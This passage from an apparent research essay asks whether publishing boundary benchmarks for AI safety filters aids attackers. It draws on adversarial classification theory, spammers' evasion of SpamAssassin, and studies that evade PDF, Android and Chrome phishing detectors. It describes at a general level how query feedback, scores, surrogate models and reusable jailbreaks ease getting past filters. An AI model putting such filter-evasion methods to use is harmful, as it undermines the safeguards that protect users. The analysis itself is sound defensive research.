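### Pairs from the policy line

The calculation so far assumes that each pair straddles the target filter's decision boundary. Most boundary benchmarks contain pairs that straddle the policy line, but the filter may treat both examples in a pair the same way. If a fraction q of the pairs also straddle the filter's boundary, and the attacker uses two queries to check each pair, the average saving per pair falls from ten queries to 10q − 2.

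Röttger and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B suggest how much q can vary. Without a safety instruction, the model fully refused 23.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so at most about that share of the pairs could straddle its boundary. The average saving would be about a third of a query. With the instruction, the model refused 87.5%, and the saving could be as high as 6.75 queries. These figures are only illustrative, because XSTest's prompts aren't steps along a line, but they show that policy pairs describe an accurate filter's boundary better than an inaccurate one's.

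When an accurate filter handles a policy pair correctly, the half it allows is harmless and so of little use to an attacker. In Lowd and Meek's terms, that half has a very high cost to the attacker, because the change that got it through also removed what the attacker wanted. For example, someone who wants help killing a person gains nothing from an answer about stopping a computer program. But if both halves of a pair are harmful and the filter blocks only one, the other is already an evasion. Finding such a pair requires testing a particular filter.

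Attackers facing a permissive filter can try the harmful request in each policy pair, but an ordinary list of harmful requests would also give them requests to try.

### Scores and yes-or-no answers

With score feedback, the attacker sees the filter's numerical score as well as whether a message was blocked, and so can tell whether the last change brought the message closer to the threshold, which a block alone doesn't reveal. If a linear filter returns its exact total, the attacker can score one message, change one feature at a time, and calculate each weight from the change in the score. With 1,000 features, this takes 1,001 queries, compared with 10,000 for the line searches.

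In this example, returning scores saves the attacker about 90% of the queries, and publishing fifty boundary pairs saves 5%. A developer worried about the pairs should therefore first check what the filter returns to its users. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, although it is not a linear filter. Rounding the scores or adding noise would make them less informative.

Published scores are more useful to an attacker than published pairs, because an exact score gives an equation about the boundary wherever the item lies, while a pair gives one only if it straddles the boundary. A benchmark owner who publishes a named filter's scores for 1,000 ordinary items may therefore reveal more about the filter than one who publishes 50 carefully chosen pairs without scores.

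### Learning from past decisions, and randomised filters

An attacker can learn from a filter's decisions even if its workings are secret. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a developer can efficiently learn a type of filter from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from a record of the filter's past decisions. The attacker's task is easier because the attacker only has to match the filter, while the developer is trying to match the true difference between good and bad messages, which the filter may not be able to capture exactly.

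Item-level results are a record of this kind, but the theorem gives limited reason to worry about a single benchmark. It guarantees a copy that agrees with the filter on most inputs similar to those in the record. That guarantee doesn't cover the unusual inputs an attacker is looking for, and a few hundred borderline items may be too few to learn from.

Vorobeychik and Li then asked whether a developer could protect a filter by making it unpredictable. In their model, the developer has two filters and chooses between them at random for each message, using the first with probability p. If the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share

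Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

If the two filters disagree on 10% of messages and the developer chooses between them with a fair coin, the attacker's copy is wrong 5% of the time. A fair coin is the developer's best choice against an attacker who crafts a message to beat one of the filters, no matter how much the filters differ in accuracy. Against indiscriminate attacks, the developer usually does best to use the more accurate filter every time.

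Even the best randomisation gives little protection from the targeted attack, which still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 95% in this example. Randomisation protects even less when the filters are more accurate, because two accurate filters must agree on most inputs. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. An attacker can also retry a message that gets past only one of the two filters, which gets through half the time on the first attempt and three-quarters of the time within two attempts.

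Randomisation makes published item-level results less dependable, since the filter may later block an input that it allowed when the researchers tested it. This matters only if the two filters differ substantially, in which case the developer must accept more errors on the inputs that the less accurate filter decides.

### When secrecy hurts the filter's owner

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) appears to show that hiding a classifier is a mistake. It studies a lender whose applicants can adjust their records, for instance by closing a credit card. The lender expects this and sets a higher bar. Applicants know how much to adjust if the lender publishes its rule. Otherwise, they guess the rule from other people's results, and some creditworthy applicants guess wrongly and are rejected.

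Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the resulting increase in the lender's error rate:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Here f is the lender's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is the rate when they respond to the real rule. Secrecy is certain to hurt the lender if the share of applicants whose outcome it changes is more than twice the error rate when the rule is public. In simulations using 20,222 real loan records, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096.

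It would be wrong to conclude that developers should publish their safety filters. Ghalme and colleagues also prove that everyone whose outcome changes would have passed under openness and fails under secrecy. That is an error when the person is creditworthy, but it is a success when the person is a fraudster. If q is the proportion of these people who deserve to pass, it follows that

price of opacity = (2q − 1) × (share of people whose outcome changes).

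Secrecy can only help the filter's owner when q, the share of people adapting to the filter who are harmless, is zero, and can only hurt when everyone adapting is harmless. The break-even point is one half if both kinds of error are equally serious. If letting a harmful request through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, secrecy hurts only when more than 10 in 11 of these people are harmless.

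Both harmless and malicious users may reword requests that an AI filter blocks. A nurse whose question about overdoses is blocked, for example, would be more likely to reword it successfully with a clear account of the rules. Most people who reword a blocked request about a topic such as political persuasion may be harmless, but the harm from one successful weapons request could outweigh the frustration of a great many users. Safety filters also differ from lending because their developers don't normally set a stricter threshold in the expectation that harmless users will learn to clear it. That expectation made secrecy very costly for the lender.

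Later work makes the choice less stark, though it also assumes users unlike most attackers. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, secrecy can multiply the owner's mistakes, by a factor that can grow with the length of people's memories. But the model assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly even after they adapt. That is plausible if applicants can change only a few facts about themselves, but much less plausible if attackers can word a request in almost any way.

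Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, let the owner publish several possible rules and keep secret which one it will use. In one synthetic test, the owner's accuracy rose from 88.4% with a single known rule to 99.2% with three possible ones. Concealing only the threshold had a limited effect. In their model, users make a change only if it would satisfy every possible rule, but an attacker who can easily retry has no reason to be so cautious.

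A filter's owner may be able to choose information that helps harmless users more than attackers. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a model in which an owner can release partial information that lets qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to game the system. For a boundary benchmark, the natural equivalent is to publish the policy and the harmless items while withholding the filter's misses.

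### From linear filters to language models

The query bounds don't transfer directly to filters built on language models. Nelson and colleagues assume that an attacker can adjust any feature freely and test the result. A language-model filter converts text into long lists of numbers, and an attacker can submit only text, so they can't set those numbers directly. Nelson and colleagues describe the same obstacle for email, along with noisy answers and filters that change while the attacker is testing them.

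There is also no reason to expect convexity. The close paraphrases that Mistral 7B treated differently suggest a boundary with many small irregularities. An attacker who can write the texts between a blocked text and an allowed one can still find a place where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the distance, but there may be many such places, and finding one reveals little about the others. A published pair is then less useful for mapping the boundary, but evasion may also be easier than the theorems suggest, because an attacker may find a gap just by trying enough paraphrases.

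The cost function is the part of the model that fits language worst. In the spam model, every changed word makes the message less valuable to its sender, but a person asking a chatbot for help can often rewrite the whole request without losing anything, since only the answer matters. Nelson and colleagues consider features that an attacker can change without penalty and find that their guarantee no longer holds. An evasion might exist anywhere among those changes, and in the worst case no efficient search will find it. This result doesn't show that such evasions are hard to find in practice.

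Finally, the theorems concern the number of queries needed to get one message through. Some jailbreaks (inputs crafted to make an AI system give help that its safeguards should block) are universal, meaning they work across many different requests, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need a new search for each request. The 5% figure also depends on having 1,000 independent directions to search, and none of these theorems gives the corresponding number for a language model. If a filter's weaknesses consist of a few reusable patterns, fifty published misses that reveal those patterns could save an attacker most of the search.

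## How quickly spammers reacted to published filter rules

SpamAssassin's developers published their entire free email filter, which gave spammers far more information than fifty published misses would. Researchers could measure how spam changed after each release by comparing archived spam from before and after it.

SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules. Most of them look for patterns in the text or in the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender, date and route. Each rule has a score, and the filter usually labels a message as spam if the scores of the rules it matches add up to more than 5.0. A spammer who reads the rules can work out which features to remove, much like the fully informed spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

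SpamAssassin listed its tests and their default scores on its website, and every installation includes a file of current scores, as SpamAssassin's *Scores* page explains. A spammer still couldn't be certain of the result on a particular server, because operators can change the scores, and the filter also consults blacklists of known spam senders and learns from examples of mail.

### The developers' argument over secrecy

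SpamAssassin's developers disagreed about how much this openness weakened the filter. In a discussion on SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* page, contributor Loren Wilton reported that after someone posted a rule's text on the users' mailing list, the rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours, and was nearly useless within a week. Yet discussions on the same list of how a rule worked had no noticeable effect, and rules that anyone could download kept working.

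Wilton found this strange and gave no data to support it. One possible explanation is that spammers who subscribe to a mailing list see each new rule on its own, while in a download it is one of hundreds. Another is that people post rules against whatever spam is arriving that week, and those campaigns may end soon anyway. If the first explanation is right, attackers may overlook a weakness in a large file but exploit it once someone points it out.

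Justin Mason, another developer, agreed that publicity was a problem but thought that secrecy would gain little, because spammers might change their methods in response to some other filter, or outsiders might rediscover the secret. Publishing rules also made more work for the writers of spam-sending software, and many spammers used pirated copies that they couldn't update. Mason would keep information secret if it could help convict a major spammer. Otherwise, he wanted the project to publish new rules faster to keep up with spammers' changes. SpamAssassin later automated this with *The "sought" ruleset*, now discontinued, which generated rules from newly trapped spam every four hours.

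SpamAssassin's page *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* says the main benefit of openness is outside review, which often revealed weaknesses in rules that had looked excellent in small tests. It also concedes that some spammers tracked the rules closely, especially the technically skilled gangs behind phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords). Many others ignored the rules. One rule looked for the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a 1990s chain letter, and still caught new copies years after the project published it.

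### One rule over seventeen months

In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, a 2005 post on his website, Mason tested how long a public rule could stay effective. The rule matched a particular format of the marker that separates the parts of an email. It caught 17.46% of the spam in a large collection from January 2004 to May 2005, and no legitimate mail.

The rule entered SpamAssassin's public code in May 2004, but most users didn't get it until version 3.0.0 came out that September. The rule should have started catching less spam in late May if spammers were watching the code, or after September if they reacted only to releases. Mason's graph shows roughly steady performance over the four months before the release and a slow decline afterwards. In May 2005, a year after publication, the rule still caught a good portion of spam.

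Mason suspected that most spammers either couldn't change the structure of their messages quickly or didn't think SpamAssassin worth the trouble, since customers of the internet provider AOL were a much larger target. The test covers only one rule, which he chose to show that some very successful rules last a long time. It is therefore weak evidence about typical rules, especially those that match a word or phrase, which a spammer can change without new software.

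### Six releases and twelve years of spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) studied many rules at once by running six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages sent between 1998 and 2010. The messages came from an archive that collects spam at trap addresses, which exist only to attract it, so they include some that an ordinary user's filter would have blocked. The researchers turned off blacklists and other rules that needed outside information, because they couldn't always recreate what that information had been in the past.

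For each message, Guerra and colleagues considered the best filter release to be the one with the most matching rules. Version 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They conclude that spammers quickly abandoned some of the tactics that the new version detected.

However, a release can stop ranking first without missing any more spam. The comparison included version 3.3.0, from 2009, whose developers had already seen the spam of 2007 and 2008. If a message from 2007 matched six rules in version 3.2.0 and seven in version 3.3.0, it counted against 3.2.0 even if both versions would have blocked it.

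Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases detected them, and version 3.2.0 looks more durable on this measure. It caught at least 98% of the messages in two of the four groups, which still made up almost 50% and about 20% of spam at the end of the period. These figures suggest that the 2007 rules would have caught roughly 70% of spam three years later, even without blacklists.

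In the same groups, some spam also got past the filter for years. The group that was largest at the end of the period had become the most common kind of spam around 2004. The releases from 2002 to 2004 caught no more than 7% of it, and the 2005 release caught 22%. Only version 3.2.0, in January 2007, caught nearly all of it. Whether or not spammers designed these messages to avoid SpamAssassin's rules, the long gaps between releases gave them plenty of time to benefit. Nineteen months passed between the 2005 release and version 3.2.0, with few rule changes in between, and another 29 months before version 3.3.0.

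### Extinction and co-existence

An earlier study by Pu and Webb, *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), used SpamAssassin's tests to track individual spam techniques. Pu and Webb described a technique as extinct if its share of spam fell to zero or nearly zero, as co-existing if it survived to the end of the study despite the filters, and its trend as complex if it varied a lot or combined different patterns. Of 495 tests, 48% showed extinction, 13% co-existence and 39% a complex trend.

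Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), using 169,274 messages from two South African collections. They classed 51% of tests as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as complex. The two studies' similar extinction rates are weaker confirmation than they seem, partly because Pu and Webb hadn't published their method of sorting the trends. Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which could count a technique as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared in their collections. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin that shared only about half of its tests with the previous version.

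Irwin and Friedman also found that messages matched almost nine tests on average. Dropping one technique might therefore not have been enough to bring a spammer's message below the threshold.

Guerra and colleagues compared how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

| Technique | Year of first rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
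|---|---|---|---|
| Fake message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer identified by a numerical address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most techniques became less common after a release, but some did not, despite the public rules against them. A spammer loses little by keeping a feature that adds few points to a message's spam score, or one that most recipients' filters ignore.

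### Did publication cause the decline?

A SpamAssassin release showed spammers the new rules and also let email operators block messages with them. Spammers whose messages were blocked had a reason to change them even if they never read the rules, so studies of whole releases can't separate the effect of publishing rules from the effect of using them. Mason's rule allows a partial separation because it was public for four months before most users had it. Its steady performance over those months suggests that few spammers reacted to publication alone, though this is a single rule.

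Some of the decline would have happened even if spammers had ignored the filter. Developers write rules to catch spam they have already seen, so the rules should fit past spam better than future spam. Each release that Guerra and colleagues studied performed best on spam from the year before it came out, except the oldest, which had no predecessor in the comparison.

Developers also tend to write rules for techniques that are common at the time, some of which are short-lived. The ten techniques with the largest declines had appeared in 11% to 28% of spam before SpamAssassin detected them, while the ten with the largest increases had appeared in only 1% to 3%. A technique near its peak can decline sharply whether or not a rule caused the decline, but one used in 1% of spam can't fall by much.

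In one of the best-known examples, spammers used HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to disguise words from filters. This trick began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released its first rules against it in version 3.0.0 in 2004. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to better filters, and Guerra and colleagues agreed, citing these rules. Publishing the rules may have sped up the decline, but it can't have started it. Other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

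The archive itself changed between 2006 and 2007, when version 3.2.0 seemed to lose its advantage. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) reports that one of the archive's traps accepted mail sent to a wide range of addresses and received a flood of spam in 2006, most of it duplicates. The archive's owner disabled the trap after 2006. If version 3.2.0 was especially good at detecting those duplicates, its share would have fallen in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing.

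Spam also changes when spammers change what they sell. Wang and colleagues found that business news was the most common topic until 2004, and that the leading topic then changed more often, with periods dominated by software, sex products, medicine and fake account notices. A new product brings new words, and often a new message format, even if filters stay the same.

A fair test would compare published rules with similar rules that the developers used privately. SpamAssassin let developers keep rules out of the public code, so this comparison was possible, but none of these studies made it. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Guerra and colleagues make. Over months or years, spam moved away from many of the techniques that SpamAssassin detected, but no one has shown how much of that change happened because spammers read the rules.

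### How spammers tested their messages

*The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers could test their messages on a filter, which was easier than reading its rules. The data came from 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Each of Cutwail's control servers ran its own copy of SpamAssassin. The system automatically ran each customer's message through the filter, and the customer could keep adjusting the message until it passed.

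This is strong evidence that publishing SpamAssassin helped attackers. Cutwail's customers had a surrogate model, a copy of the filter that they could test privately, for free and as often as they liked. They benefited from being able to run the filter and didn't need to understand its rules, so distributing the software with unreadable rules would have given them the same private test.

Spammers may also have tested filters that they couldn't copy. In *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues (2008) report infiltrating another network, Storm, and finding a message template that went to just four addresses at large email providers. A few hours later, a modified version went to the same addresses. The researchers suspected that Storm's operator was checking new messages against the providers' live filters. They suggested that a provider might catch a campaign early by watching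 for such tests, which it couldn't see if spammers ran them on a private copy of the filter.

AOL had a similar experience with a secret filter that compared incoming messages to find mass mailings. Spammers responded by adding random text to make each copy different. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that the random text was aimed at open-source filters that worked the same way, but they later read in a spam-sending program's documentation that its makers had added the feature to beat AOL. The developers suggest that spammers worked out how AOL's filter operated by trial and error, possibly with test accounts. AOL's size made the effort worthwhile despite the secrecy.

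### Good words with and without feedback

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) compares what spammers could learn from public information with what more they could learn by testing the filter. It simulates spammers who add words typical of legitimate mail to get past a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights in a way that usually makes fewer errors. Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through.

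| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public text | 898 | 845 |
| Much more common in public text than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing the filter | 59, after 3,083 queries | 20, after 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found by testing the filter | 29, after 61,982 queries | 9, after 68,987 queries |

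Public information alone was enough to beat both filters, but direct testing reduced the number of added words by 74% for naive Bayes and by 94% for maximum entropy. The real advantage of testing is probably larger, because the first two rows use whichever of four public text sources worked best against each filter, and a spammer without feedback couldn't have known which to choose. News articles worked best against naive Bayes, requiring 112 added words, but the same method and source required 735 against maximum entropy.

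The public text consisted of old news articles, samples of written and spoken English, and posts from internet discussion groups, all unrelated to either filter. For the second row, Lowd and Meek also used a month of messages from a public spam archive. Comparing word frequencies in the news articles with those in the archive cut the number of words needed to beat naive Bayes from 1,350 to 112. A dataset that helps defenders study spam can therefore help attackers too, although this one would have added little in practice because spammers have plenty of spam of their own.

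The extra queries are more worthwhile against a larger target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. A small organisation's filter may therefore be safer from direct testing than from attacks that use public information, because spammers can repeat those attacks against every target with no extra work.

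The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Under the strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on messages that included the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally, or more. The test used the same list of good words before and after retraining, so it shows only that a filter can recover from a known attack. Spammers could then look for new words, so the defence works only if developers retrain faster than spammers can find them.

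### Public test collections

The main public tests of spam filters came from the spam track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where research groups compare systems on shared data. Cormack (2007), who coordinated the track, describes the 2006 round, in which nine groups took part. The organisers used two public collections, with 37,822 English and 64,620 Chinese messages, and two private ones drawn from two people's mail. Groups submitted their filters for testing on the private mail before they received the public collections.

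In the basic test, a filter judged messages in order and learned the right answer after each one. A harder version delayed each answer until the filter had judged about 1,000 more messages, since real users are slow to report mistakes. The score was roughly the chance that a filter would rate a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. The best filter on the English collection scored 0.054% with immediate answers and 0.167% with delayed ones. Overall, filters did about as well on public mail as on private mail, which suggests that the public collections were a reasonable substitute for real inboxes.

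The TREC results contradicted the common belief that spammers made filtering methods obsolete as fast as developers invented them. Cormack (2008) notes this belief in *Email Spam Filtering*, a review that warns against unsubstantiated beliefs in the field. The 2006 mail was no harder to filter than the 2005 collections, and both the best and the typical filter had improved. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), a student project, had similarly found little change in SpamAssassin's effectiveness over two years as both the filter and the spam evolved. Both findings concern filters that kept changing, so they don't show that a fixed set of public rules would have stayed effective.

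Cormack made the public collections available for anyone to download, but there is no sign that spammers used them. The tools researchers found inside spam networks were SpamAssassin and live test accounts. This is weak evidence that spammers didn't use the collections, because they could have downloaded them unnoticed, but there are also good reasons to expect little use. Spammers would have learned little from the spam in the collections. The legitimate mail was potentially more valuable, since Lowd and Meek had assumed that real legitimate mail was hard for a spammer to get and used news articles instead. But the 12,910 legitimate messages in the English collection came from the web, where spammers could already have found them.

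## Which disclosed details helped evade malware and phishing detectors

Cutwail's customers had a complete copy of SpamAssassin, so their success doesn't show which details helped them most. Researchers have studied this more directly by giving simulated attackers some details of a malware (harmful software) detector and withholding others. Malware detectors measure features of a file, such as its size or number of fonts, and an algorithm learns from labelled training data which features suggest malware. An attacker may know the features, the training data or the algorithm, and may also get feedback by submitting files to the detector. The labelled items in a boundary benchmark most resemble training data, and the results for each item are a record of feedback.

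### Features and training data

PDFrate was a free online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. It used a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, and the score was the percentage of its 1,000 trees that classified the file as malicious. Its creators had publicly described 135 of its 202 features, and anyone could obtain one of the datasets they had trained it on. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) used this information to attack the live service.

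Every simulated attacker knew the 135 features and could alter 68 of them without breaking the malware. Some also knew the algorithm, the training data or both. The rest used a different algorithm and a dataset of the same size, which the researchers collected from web searches and VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products.

For each attack, the researchers modified 100 malicious files and submitted only the finished versions to PDFrate. The originals all came from PDFrate's training data, which should have made them harder to disguise, and 97 of them had received a score of 100%. One method made each malicious file imitate harmless ones. The other looked for changes that would fool a surrogate model. The second method doesn't work on random forests, so the researchers tested it only in scenarios where the attacker didn't know the algorithm.

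| What the attacker knew | Method | Median score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Imitation | About 42% |
| Features | Surrogate model | About 33% |
| Features and algorithm | Imitation | About 37% |
| Features and training data | Surrogate model | About 29% |
| Features, algorithm and training data | Imitation | About 28% |

The best attack that relied on features alone cut the median score from almost 100% to 33%, and adding the training data and the algorithm lowered it only to 28%. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features mattered most, but their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include an attacker who lacked the features. The 33% and 28% results also came from different attack methods. When the attacker used only imitation, knowing the algorithm lowered the median by about 5 points, and having the real training data lowered it by another 9.

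Having the training data also helped attackers predict their scores more accurately. An attacker with the right algorithm but substitute data expected a median score of 18% based on private tests, but PDFrate gave those files 37%. With the real training data, the attacker expected 29% and got 28%. Someone who can submit only one file, or who wants to avoid attention, would value an accurate prediction more than a slightly lower score.

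These results suggest that publishing a dataset helps attackers little if they can easily collect similar examples. A dataset of rare examples could help them more. If the developer trained the filter on the published examples, those examples also help an attacker build an accurate private copy of it. Otherwise, they are closer to the substitute data in this experiment.

PDFrate's creators had proposed defending the detector by adding examples of an expected attack to its training data. When Šrndić and Laskov tested this defence on their own copy of PDFrate, it worked against the expected attack, but accuracy against a different one fell below 10%. A developer who trains on published evasions may therefore block those evasions but remain exposed to others.

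### When the attacker has to guess the features

Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017), in *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, did include attackers who did not know the detector's features. They rebuilt DREBIN, an Android malware detector that is a linear filter like those Lowd and Meek studied. They tested all eight combinations of an attacker knowing or not knowing its features, training data and algorithm, using 1,010 malicious apps that their copy detected.

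In the main test, attackers could add any feature but remove only those they could disguise without breaking the app. Knowing either the features or the training data was enough to reduce detection from 100% to 0%. Attackers who knew only the algorithm, or nothing at all, reduced it to 12%. In a harder test, where attackers could remove features but not add them, knowing the features helped more than knowing the training data, which supports Šrndić and Laskov's conclusion about features. Attackers who knew the features but not the training data cut detection to below 30%, while an attacker with only the training data cut it to 55%. Knowing the algorithm made little difference in either test.

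The 12% figure probably exaggerates what an uninformed attacker could do. Abaid and colleagues had these attackers guess the features from earlier research, and DREBIN used so many features that the guesses overlapped with the real ones. The malicious apps in the attackers' substitute data also came from DREBIN's collection, although the researchers removed those apps from the training data for their copy of DREBIN. Most of the attacks changed lists of features rather than working apps, though the one real app the researchers modified did evade their copy.

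Keeping the features secret helped defenders much more when Abaid and colleagues replaced DREBIN's algorithm with a random forest. Attackers who had to guess the features then barely reduced detection. But the random forest was a poor detector to begin with, catching only 4% of malware after training on DREBIN's original data and 50% after training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless apps.

### Feedback without inside knowledge

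An attacker with good feedback may not need any of these details. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes EvadeML, a system that needed only a detector's scores and a rough idea of what kind of features it used. EvadeML made random changes to a malicious PDF, kept the more promising versions, and ran them on an isolated computer to check that they were still harmful. For all 500 starting files, it found versions that evaded a copy of PDFrate and versions that evaded Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion.

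On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. Most of that time was spent checking that the files still worked. The computer could check about 1,000 versions an hour, which is fewer than 270 in 16 minutes. The median attack on Lowd and Meek's spam filters, which gave only yes-or-no feedback, took at least 9,000 queries. The filters and the goals differed, but the gap fits the theory that attackers need to search much less when they can see scores.

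The conditions favoured the attacker, because both detectors ran on the researchers' own computer, returned exact scores, allowed unlimited attempts and never adapted. Xu and colleagues think that hiding the scores might make their method unworkable, though they didn't test this. Hidost was also a weak target, because it had flagged only 502 of 1,384 suitable malicious files before anyone tried to disguise them.

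EvadeML saved time by reusing changes that had worked before. Fifteen short sequences of changes let 400 of the 500 files evade PDFrate, and a one-step sequence worked on 155. The 5% estimate for fifty published pairs is therefore far too low for PDFrate. A benchmark that published 15 well-chosen evasions alongside the original files could have saved an attacker most of the search, even if it left out the scores.

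Published misses can also harm developers whose detectors the researchers never tested, because an input that evades one detector may also evade another, which is called transfer. For 388 of the 500 files, the versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate. The versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. Evading Hidost required changes to a file's structure that also affected PDFrate's features, but most of the changes that evaded PDFrate had little effect on Hidost.

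Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal and see the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products without buying any of them. This feedback is imperfect. Košťál and Jureček (2026) point out in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* that a product may run on VirusTotal with different settings from the version customers use, for instance without online analysis of how a file behaves. Their own automated requests also had a daily limit. These studies show researchers using VirusTotal to test evasions, but don't measure how often criminals do the same.

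### A filter inside every browser

Attackers had even better access to the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, because anyone with Chrome had a copy. The filter added up the weights of 2,130 rules to decide whether a web page looked like phishing. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted the rules from the browser, which then had over a billion users.

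Google had tried to hide the features by hashing them, which replaces each one with a fixed-length code that nobody can directly reverse. But most of the features were short phrases or parts of web addresses, so the researchers could guess them and check whether the codes matched. They recovered 84.8% of the rules completely and another 9.2% in part. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter in the latest version of Chrome. Adding two or three features of a single type was enough to get a typical page through.

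Google regularly sent browsers an updated model, but guessing the features took only about a day of computing, so an attacker could have repeated the work after each update. Chrome also checked pages against lists of known phishing addresses, which this attack didn't affect.

Attackers could study their own copy of this filter, so they would have learned little more from a benchmark. The same is true of AI safety filters that anyone can download.

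### EMBER2024's challenge set

The closest thing to a boundary benchmark in malware research is part of *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a dataset built from 3.2 million files. It updates EMBER, a widely used dataset from 2018. CrowdStrike, which employs one of the creators, says in a blog post, *EMBER2024* (2025), that the original EMBER was too easy. Its first detector scored 0.999 out of 1, so researchers had almost no room to show an improvement.

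The new dataset includes a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the products on VirusTotal flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues included a file only if at least five unrelated products flagged it in a scan 30 or more days later. Without the later scan, they couldn't have distinguished missed malware from harmless software.

Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on the main dataset and tested it on three groups of malicious files, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. The score in this table summarises how well the detector catches malware without raising false alarms, across all thresholds.

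| Malicious files in the test | Malicious share of all files | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families of malware absent from the training data | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.572 |

This score tends to fall when malware is rare, which makes the first and last rows hard to compare. But malware was even rarer in the second test, and the detector did much better there, so rarity can't explain most of the drop. The files that commercial products had missed were also hard for a detector that wasn't used to choose them. On the challenge set, detectors trained on a single file type scored from 0.24 for Android apps to 0.85 for programs built with Microsoft's .NET software, so developers can see where they most need to improve.

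Joyce and colleagues published hashes, labels, features and 14 trained detectors, but not the files. The hash of a whole file is much safer to publish than the hash of a short phrase, because nobody can guess an entire program. A file's hash identifies it only to people who already have a copy or can get one. Defenders can train and test a detector with the features, but nobody can run them as a program. The features do show attackers some general traits of malware that initially escaped detection.

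The protection is incomplete because people with the right kind of VirusTotal account can download the files, and Joyce and colleagues supply code for doing so. The same access also lets defenders obtain malware that attackers test on VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues mention only that they can't legally share the harmless files, and don't say they withheld any for security. CrowdStrike, however, lists "hiding defender capabilities from attackers" among the general barriers to publishing security datasets.

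Waiting for detection reduces the risk further because at least five products will detect any of these files that an attacker reuses. But up to 65 others might still miss it, and the products that detect it may detect only that file, not the method used to disguise it.

A safety-filter benchmark would be harder to publish in this form, because anyone who can read a harmful prompt can use it.

Researchers have used the original EMBER dataset for both defence and offence. Joyce and colleagues sorted a sample of the papers that cite it, with help from an AI model, and found that 36.2% were about defence and 18.1% about offence, such as evading detectors. The offensive papers are academic research, so they don't show how much the dataset helped criminals.

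### Whether evasions transfer to commercial products

EMBER's public detector is easy to obtain as a surrogate model, but evasions designed for it often fail against other detectors. Košťál and Jureček started with 18,750 files that the 2018 detector had caught. Using five programs that automatically disguise malware, they changed 98.4% of these files so that it no longer flagged them. Programs that had learned to beat this detector did much worse against commercial products on VirusTotal, especially ten leading ones, though some of the others were very easy to fool. The researchers didn't check whether the modified files still worked, so even these results may overstate the threat.

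The 2018 detector did not represent modern products well. It caught only 42.1% of the unmodified files in one of the two malware collections, while the EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6% and was harder to evade.

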